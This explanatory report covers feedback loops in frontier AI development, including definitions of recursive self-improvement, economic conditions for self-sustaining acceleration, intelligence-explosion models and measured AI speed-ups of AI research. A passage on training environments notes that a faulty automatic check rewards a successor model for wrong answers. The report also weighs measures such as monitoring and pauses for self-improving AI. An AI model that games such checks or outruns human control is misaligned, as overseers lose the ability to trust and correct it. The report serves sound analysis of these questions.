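# Feedback Loops in Frontier AI Development and the Limits of Intervening at One Point

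## What the feedback loop argument claims

Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable current AI systems, now use those systems to help build the next ones. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a change to the training method would make models learn faster. An AI model writes the code for a small-scale experiment, runs it, fixes any errors and reports the result. If the change works, the company uses it to train its next model, which is then more capable than it would otherwise have been. The new model takes on a larger share of the next round of experiments.

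According to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

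This picture suggests two different claims that are easy to conflate. The first is that AI progress feeds itself, because better systems do more research and that research yields better systems. The second is that, because of this feedback, slowing progress at any single point achieves little.

Evidence that AI progress feeds itself does not establish that slowing it at one point is futile. A feedback loop is a chain of causes, so removing one link would seem to stop it. Someone could even conclude that every link is a good place to intervene, because a change at any link affects all later rounds. The conclusion that intervention is futile requires further premises: that several loops run side by side and the others continue when one weakens, that developers can find substitutes for whatever a rule restricts, or that another company or country will do what the restricted one cannot. Each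 of these could be true or false regardless of how strong the loop is.

### From Good's machine to "recursive self-improvement"

The idea that AI progress could feed itself is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) described a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) opens its collection of competing definitions with the key passage from Good's paper. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted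 at organism.earth).

The process got its usual name, "recursive self-improvement", later. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, with popularising the term in texts of 2001 and 2008. They call its origin unclear but think it plausibly began in those texts. Yudkowsky used it to describe a "seed AI" that understands its own workings and rewrites them. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *recursive self improvement* keeps that strict sense, in which a system must improve its own ability to make improvements. Human progress does not qualify by that standard, because people have passed on knowledge for some fifty thousand years with the same brains.

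Yudkowsky expected a process of this kind to "either flatline or blow up", because he thought only a finely tuned rate of diminishing returns would produce gradual progress. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and expected improvements to accumulate slowly, with no sharp break. Today's practice does not settle the dispute, because people and models build new systems together, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about a machine that edits itself.

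### Why the term misleads

Writers in 2026 use "recursive self-improvement" for very different situations. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon taper off. AISI notes that the term often refers only to full automation, with no human intervention. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, who co-wrote that piece, distinguished two versions the same month: a "maximalist" one, in which AI builds its successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs compounds. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loosest definitions, which require only that a technology contribute to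 its own improvement, would cover almost any technology in history. The claim that recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore true under Ord's definition but false under Anthropic's, even if both agree on the facts.

What lies between the extremes is a spectrum, and Anthropic's account of its own work gives a fair idea of it:

- From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code and documents themselves.
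- From 2023 to 2025, chatbots produced short pieces of code, which people copied into their editors.
- In 2025 and 2026, coding agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files.
- By mid-2026, agents ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents.
- At an unknown future date, agents might build and train models themselves. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop", and says that it has not happened and is not inevitable.

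Experts disagree about how far current tools will lead along this path. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the question in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers expect fully automated AI research, while others expect a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose milestones Cunningham includes in the collection, distinguishes three points at the far end of the spectrum. At "adequacy", machines could just barely keep a field going with no people in it. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the field more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise productivity. An AI company could pass adequacy and still have good reasons to keep its researchers.

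Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also questions what the "self" in the term refers to. In current practice, the thing that improves is a company, with staff, chips, data and a series of models that each help make the next, rather than one program editing its own files. Salvaggio also compares a fully closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where repetition turns the sound into noise. The comparison does not prove that AI research would go the same way, but it illustrates how a loop can amplify errors as readily as improvements.

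The most consequential confusion is between full automation and acceleration, because fully automated research can still slow down. Suppose that AI systems have replaced every researcher at a company with a fixed stock of chips, and that each doubling in software efficiency lets the company run twice as many of these AI researchers, who then do twice as much research in the same time. If the next doubling takes three times as much research as the last one, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. If it takes only one and a half times as much research, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. The two cases differ only in how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

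Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's "unquestionably", arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the process hits a bottleneck, an input so scarce and hard to replace that adding more of the others brings little. They prefer to ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems are enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training hardware. Progress can also speed up with people still involved at every step, if AI makes those people more productive. In a September 2026 comment on data from Anthropic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes between delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Narayanan says that evidence of one is not evidence of the next.

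The term "intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. Other writers mean something less extreme, such as several years of AI progress happening in one year. Ord doubts that anyone working on models with infinite growth believes capabilities would literally become infinite; the models are meant to describe part of the path before progress reaches some limit.

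### Loops, delays and quantities

A reinforcing loop is a chain of causes in which an increase in something leads to a further increase in the same thing. Savings grow this way when the interest is added to them and earns interest itself. A balancing loop is a chain in which an increase triggers something that reduces it, as when a warm room causes a thermostat to shut off the heating.

AI development has both kinds of loop. The research process described above is reinforcing. A possible balancing loop involves a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the letter in its report on such research. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without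 stopping it. Rapid progress had provoked a demand for slower progress, but the loop closes only if someone with authority acts on the letter.

Delay is the time a change takes to travel all the way around a loop, which Ord calls the generation time. For example, if researchers discover a training method in March, it speeds up their own work only once they can use a model trained with it, perhaps in the autumn. Delays affect balancing loops too. A thermostat that reacts an hour late lets the room overheat, and a law that takes two years to pass may address models that nobody uses any more.

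Economists use elasticity to describe how strong a loop is. Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more researchers produce half a percent more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. They then add the strengths of the separate loops. Their method therefore gives some support both to those who think one point can matter a great deal and to those who reply that other loops will remain.

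Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. It doubles when the computing required halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that matches GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text. The researchers note that a fuller measure would also count what models can do after the basic stage of training, and would account for gains that depend on a model's size.

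Computing capacity, or compute, has three uses that matter here:

- Training compute builds models, e.g. the months-long run that produces a new flagship system.
- Experimental compute tests research ideas, e.g. a hundred small training runs that compare ways of filtering data.
- Inference compute runs finished models, e.g. when an agent writes code for a researcher or a chatbot answers a customer.

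A company can move many of its chips from one use to another, but it cannot use the same chip for everything at once. This is one reason a very capable model does not automatically make research fast. The model may generate more ideas than the company has chips to test.

### Which loops are involved

AI development contains more than the research loop. The main ones are these:

- Research: AI systems improve AI software, which yields better AI systems.
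- Chips: AI systems help to design and produce better hardware, which provides more compute for building AI systems.
- Money and data: companies sell access to their models, and the revenue pays for larger ones, while use of the models generates data for training.
- Reactions: a company speeds up because a rival has released a stronger model, or a government restricts a technology because it has become alarming. Some of these reactions are reinforcing and others balancing.

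The loops also reinforce one another. Cunningham and colleagues describe how higher economic output can finance more compute and data collection, easing shortages that would otherwise slow research. This is the most serious reason to doubt measures aimed at one point. If a company's research stalls because it lacks chips, it may be able to buy them with income from its existing products. But a company that loses income also has less to spend on its next model.

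### Three meanings of "ineffective"

The case for slowing down rests largely on the concern that other work might not keep up. AISI warns that faster capability gains could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safety measures. Ord lists restrictions that companies or governments might adopt for self-improving AI: careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on monthly capability growth, enforced pauses at set capability levels, and bans on certain approaches. All of them act on the research loop. Narayanan thinks a fully closed research process is arguably easier to regulate than the amount of compute a model uses. Someone who calls such measures ineffective could mean any of three things.

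By one standard, a measure fails if the loop keeps accelerating. Suppose successive doublings in AI progress take 12 months, then 9, then a little under 7. A measure that makes each one a third longer changes these to 16, 12 and 9. Progress still accelerates, so the measure has failed by this standard. But the third doubling now arrives after 37 months instead of about 28, and the nine extra months may be very useful to people trying to make the systems safe.

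Another is that the delay is short. A waiting period is a rule that keeps a newly trained model out of research on more capable models for a fixed time, such as a month. During that month, staff keep working with the previous model and new chips keep arriving, so the next model might come only a week or two late. Whether that counts as failure depends on what people could do with the time. If a week's delay lets testers find a dangerous flaw, it is worth more than a longer delay without testing.

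The third is that the activity moves elsewhere. A cap on the share of compute a company may spend on research could lead it to hire more people, or to relabel research as product development. A rule in one country could shift work to another. The outcome then depends on who else can do the work and how far behind they are. If a rival is only a few weeks behind, a measure can completely stop the acceleration inside the company that obeys it and still barely change when the world first has a given capability.

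## The conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues use an inequality to compare growing research effort with rising difficulty. They start from a standard model of innovation and add one input at a time to show what each loop contributes and which numbers the conclusion depends on.

### Research by people alone

The economist Charles Jones published the starting model in 1995. Applied to AI, it has three quantities: algorithmic efficiency (A), research labour (L), and the amount of algorithmic efficiency that researchers add per year (Ȧ, an A with a dot). The usual form is:

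Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers contribute. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same staff improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

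Acceleration depends on the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, written ε(A→Ȧ), which equals 1 − β in this model. If it is above 1, a 1% rise in existing efficiency raises yearly progress by more than 1%, so the growth rate climbs even if the number of researchers stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1. One reason is that researchers can make each discovery only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

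With only people doing the research, then, progress would slow down unless companies kept hiring.

### Adding AI to the research staff

The next version adds AI capabilities (C), which depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute. Capabilities now help produce improvements, so A affects Ȧ both directly, through what researchers already know, and indirectly, through better AI systems that do research.

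As noted earlier, elasticities multiply along a route and separate routes add up. Suppose that 1% more efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises yearly improvements by 0.3%. The strength of the research loop is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and if the direct effect is 0.3, the total is 0.9. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that this total exceeds 1:

ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C) × ε(C→Ȧ) > 1

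If the total is 0.9, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so the rate gradually falls toward zero. If the total is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If better AI systems increase the total to 1.1, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%.

A loop can have a large effect without reaching the threshold. In this example, removing AI from research would leave only the direct effect of 0.3, and each doubling of efficiency would then cut the growth rate by 38% instead of 7%. In reality, the supply of people and compute is also growing fast, so a company's progress could accelerate for years even with a total below 1.

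### Loops that run through money

Better AI systems also earn money, which pays for more compute and data. The full model needs several more symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Ȧ | Algorithmic efficiency added per year |
| C | AI capabilities |
| Y | Economic output, or the revenue of a single AI company |
| T | Training compute |
| D | Data |
| E | Experimental compute |
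| K | Inference compute used for research |
| ε(X→Z) | Percentage change in Z when X rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed |

Using a method from a growth model with several research sectors, Cunningham and colleagues find that acceleration sustains itself if three channels add up to more than 1:

- **Research:** ε(A→C) × ε(C→Ȧ) ÷ (1 − ε(A→Ȧ))
- **Money for training compute and data:** ε(C→Y) × (ε(T→C) + ε(D→C))
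- **Money for research compute:** ε(A→C) × ε(C→Y) × (ε(E→Ȧ) + ε(K→Ȧ)) ÷ (1 − ε(A→Ȧ))

The first channel is the research loop divided by the gap between the direct effect of existing knowledge and 1. This measures how much of that gap the loop fills. In the earlier example, the gap is 0.7 and the research loop is 0.6, so this channel is about 0.86.

In the second channel, revenue from a better model pays for a larger training run, which produces a still better model even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. In the third channel, the revenue buys chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, which then find better algorithms.

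Because the channels add up, acceleration can sustain itself even if no single channel is strong enough to sustain it alone. If the channels were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the total would be 1.1. The formula assumes that additions to compute and data grow in proportion to output, and that neither the direct effect of knowledge nor the second channel exceeds 1.

Nobody has yet calibrated the full condition, which requires five elasticities that the simpler version does not, including how much output rises with AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the research channel, partly because they expect the economic loops to be slower. Their threshold is therefore stricter than the full condition. For example, if the two money channels together contributed 0.3, the research channel would need to reach only 0.7.

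### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

For the calibration, they combine researchers, experimental compute and inference compute into a single quantity, research effort (R). The condition then has three factors:

r × ε(C→R) × ε(A→C) > 1

The first factor, r, is the return to research, defined as the ratio λ/β of the two exponents in the Jones model. During steady growth, additional effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding improvements, so r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency is estimated to triple every year. Staff numbers and chips have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

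The third factor, ε(A→C), is the effect of efficiency on capabilities. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a score about 15 points higher. If C is defined as the exponential of the index, this gives an elasticity of about 6.5. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

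Under this definition, the middle factor, ε(C→R), is the proportional rise in research effort from one more index point. It must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, one extra point raises research effort by about 15%. With a return of 1, efficiency also rises by about 15%, which adds about one more point (0.15 × 6.5).

Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

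To estimate how much each point of capability speeds up engineers, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start of this period and a fourfold one at the end. The fourfold figure comes from an Anthropic staff survey, and they consider it very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each point of capability would produce a little more than half a point of further capability. Reaching 15% per point would have required a speed-up of more than ninefold over the same period.

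### How much the calibration can bear

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates besides the one they use. The table below repeats their calculation for four of these growth rates, with everything else unchanged:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain in research effort per index point |
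|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest figure comes from a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of training. If that figure is right and research effort has only tripled each year, the threshold falls to 7% and the 9% estimate is already above it. But research effort has probably grown faster than that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return to research and raises the threshold again. No company publishes what it spends on inference for research, so outsiders cannot tell whether the higher figure or the faster growth moves the threshold more.

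The weakest input is the effect of AI capabilities on research effort, for which the researchers say they have almost no evidence. A survey of engineers measures how much faster people complete their own tasks, but research effort also includes compute, so that speed-up raises total effort by less. The comparison also mixes models, because the 16 points run up to Opus 4.8 while the engineers who reported a fourfold gain were describing Claude Mythos Preview.

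Another way to estimate this factor is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to AI inference by a number describing how well more capable AI researchers substitute for more numerous ones. Existing estimates imply that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and at 0.15 the whole budget would not be enough. These estimates date from 2023 and combine two separate studies, so they are weak evidence, but they support the same conclusion as the 9% figure.

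The figure is an average over a period in which coding agents went from novelties to standard tools, so it may well be rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim that this happened, but they note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that acceleration was probably not self-sustaining over the period they examined, but could become so in the near future.

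Two of them, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for identifying what to measure. The gap between 9% and 15% is not reassuring, because a plausible change in one input can close it.

### Higher estimates of the return to research

Other researchers have estimated r directly and found higher values. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares progress in three fields of AI with the number of papers published in each, used as a proxy for research effort. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, and the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and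 error) both include values well below 1.

Much of the difference from a return of 1 comes from how researchers measure effort. Ho and Whitfill also estimated the return using OpenAI's inputs after late 2022 instead of paper counts. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. If compute has a weight of two thirds, these figures give a return just below 1, close to the value Cunningham's group uses.

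Neither measure of effort is good. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting one company's inputs leaves out academic research, which probably grows more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated return.

The estimates may also be too high. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that software progress and compute grew together over the period the data cover. Some of the gains credited to better software may only have been possible because training runs were getting larger. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

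Results from neighbouring fields do not narrow the range much. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

In Cunningham's calculation, a return of 1.2 would lower the threshold from 15% to about 13%. A return of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, would lower it to about 8%, so the 9% estimate would slightly exceed it.

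### What full automation would change

The higher estimates matter most if AI systems take over all of the research. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of AI researchers would then rise in proportion to software quality, which would make the last two factors in the three-factor condition multiply to 1. Acceleration would then require r > 1. On the 9% estimate, the two factors currently multiply to about 0.56, so acceleration requires r to be above about 1.8.

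They then work out how fast progress would accelerate, taking averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the two exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01:

1. The growth rate of software quality is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
3. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
4. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings.
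5. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, this point arrives after about 17 months.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data, and any immediate jump in research effort when automation is complete.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between them determines how fast, so the size of λ matters too. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17.

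Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective return could fall by a factor of three if the number of AI researchers grows but the compute for their experiments does not. That would put all of their estimates below 1, which could change the conclusion. It is still unclear how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got different answers from two versions of the same model.

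Progress could still be fast with a return below 1. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and full automation has already shortened the first doubling to one month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still becomes about 30 times better within a year.

### Which equations explode

If the 17-month calculation is continued, capability becomes infinite in about 19 months, because each doubling takes 76% as long as the last and infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The pace reaches ten times today's level in month 17, two months before that point. Ord finds that such results depend on two modelling choices that are easy to overlook.

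The first is the shape of the equation. Most models make yearly progress proportional to a power of A. With that restriction, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Other shapes behave differently:

| Yearly progress is proportional to | Growth of A over time | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | A straight line | No |
| √A | The square of time | No |
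| A | Exponential | No |
| A × log(A) | An exponential of an exponential | No |
| A^1.001 | Faster than any exponential | Yes |
| A² | A hyperbola | Yes |

The fourth row could describe AI research if, for example, each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. Progress would then speed up forever without becoming infinite on any date. More generally, rising growth rates do not show that a process will reach infinity in a finite time. An intelligence measure that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on would still be finite on every date.

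The second choice is to treat feedback as continuous. In reality each trip around the loop takes time, and Ord shows that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if these generation times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, and the improvements add up without limit. If each generation takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into a given period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are.

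If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. But if the generations take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so growth doesn't become infinite in a finite time, even if every generation brings a huge improvement.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero, because training runs and chip production take time. It is more plausible that growth rates would rise as AI takes over research, level off at a fast exponential once the loop cannot get any shorter, and then fall as capabilities approach some ceiling. This is only limited reassurance, because if automation made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year even without further acceleration.

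A single measurement can show whether the 15% threshold is met, and so whether the growth rate is rising at the current level of capability. Whether an explosion follows depends on how the elasticities and generation times change afterwards. Ord therefore treats a measured elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and suggests that AI companies should report their generation times.

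### Rising difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds difficulty and delay into one model. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people that one patient infects. Here it describes how much further improvement one improvement leads to:

Reproduction number = χ × a ÷ σ

The recursive gain (a) is how strongly better AI could raise research productivity. The closure (χ) is the fraction of this gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. The hardening rate (σ) is how quickly further progress gets harder. The reproduction number is the gain times the closure, divided by the hardening rate (aχ/σ). Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. For instance, a gain of 3, a closure of 0.5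 and a hardening rate of 2 give a reproduction number of 0.75, so improvements fade.

The threshold is closely related to the one Cunningham's group derives. In this model, the formula does not include the general pace of research. More staff or money speeds up progress, but it also means reaching the harder problems sooner, so the reproduction number stays the same unless the extra resources also improve the gain or the closure. A company can therefore advance quickly without a self-amplifying loop, and a loop can pass the threshold before anyone notices unusual acceleration.

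Delay limits how fast the loop amplifies improvements, but not whether it amplifies them. When research is already very fast, the growth rate of a small improvement approaches the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the delay. At that rate, with a reproduction number of 1.5, an improvement doubles in size about every ten months if the delay is six months, and about every 20 months if the delay is one year.

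Rising difficulty can also end the acceleration. If there is a ceiling on what the current approach to AI can achieve, the hardening rate grows as capabilities get closer to it, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new approach could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations. Without feedback, AI reaches broadly human-level ability after 24 years and a much higher "superintelligent" level 72 years later. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that never exceeds 1, shortens the second interval to 53 years. Somewhat stronger feedback, with a number that exceeds 1 only slightly and briefly, shortens it to 12 years, and the strongest feedback shortens it to less than six months. The levels and feedback strengths are assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts, but the simulations show that feedback can change the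 timing by decades whether or not the reproduction number exceeds 1.

The model also applies to several companies that learn from one another. Suppose one unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 units at the other. Neither company's loop is self-amplifying on its own, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, three companies with strong exchange get from human-level to superintelligent AI in 2.8 years. Companies with stronger internal loops but little exchange take 6.1 years, even though they put more effort into research.

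## How AI systems speed up AI research, and by how much

The weakest input in the calibration above is how much a more capable model raises research effort. Companies and outside evaluators have tried to measure this by counting code, surveying staff, checking how often agents finish their tasks, and tracking how fast the resulting models improve. Their results range from 1.1 to 12 times, largely because these methods measure different things.

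### Which steps researchers hand over

Epoch AI divides frontier AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) applies this scheme to the text that coding agents produced for the company's research staff. In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text.

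A more capable model speeds up research first by writing ordinary code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Before the company released its Claude Code agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Agents then run the experiments and fix what breaks. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that has taken over the questions.

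Agents also write kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. This work suits them because a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and measure how long it takes.

AI systems can also speed up AI research by producing training material. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in "environments", which are tasks with an automatic check of the result. A model good at programming can write both the tasks and the checks, and its successor then trains on them. Better models can write harder tasks, but a faulty check will reward the successor for wrong answers.

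Agents have only begun to take over the work of proposing ideas. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

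The same division of labour appears outside AI companies. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by people in many occupations. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

Anthropic has also tried to compare the research decisions of people and AI models directly. It took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or the AI had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

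The test used only moments when a person had chosen badly, so these percentages do not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. In a second set of 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If 64% and 20% held for all bad and good choices, Claude would win more often than not only if researchers chose badly more than two thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of improvement, since the moments stayed the same while the models changed.

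### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a clear case of AI improving the training of the models it runs on. The user supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Gemini proposes changes, and the system runs and scores each modified program. The system stores the best programs in a database and uses some of them as examples for Gemini in the next round.

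Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a rule for dividing large matrices into blocks that suit the chip. This made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Google DeepMind said this kind of optimisation used to take engineers months and now takes days.

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. Since this cut total training time by only 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about a twentieth of that time, which is why a large speedup to one component saved little overall.

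The estimates from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much such a gain speeds up further research. If tenfold training compute adds 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 1% saving adds about 0.065 points. At 9% more research effort per point, that gives about 0.6% more effort and, with a return to research of 1, a further 0.6% of efficiency. Later rounds add 0.3%, then 0.2%, and so on, until the original 1% has led to about 1.4% more. The 9% figure describes Anthropic in 2025 and 2026, so this calculation only illustrates how a loop can amplify improvements without running away. Each round also takes months, because the gain reaches AlphaEvolve only after Google has trained a new Gemini model and put it to use.

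Anthropic runs a similar test whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs are unlikely to speed up by as much.

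A later example from real work involved repair instead of optimisation. A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little guidance. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would have expected it to take two to three days. The fix did not make any model more capable, but it let model development resume sooner.

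### How much agents do, and how often they succeed

By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, puts the median at $2,400 a day. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

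The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding inference rose a hundredfold, doubling about every four weeks. It must have started below 1%, and it cannot keep growing at that rate for long. The rise shows how quickly a company can shift some of its chips to running agents. It doesn't measure how much work the agents save, because an hour of agent time may replace an hour of a researcher's work, a few minutes of it, or none.

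Success rates are more informative. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but Udinmwen notes that they failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models.

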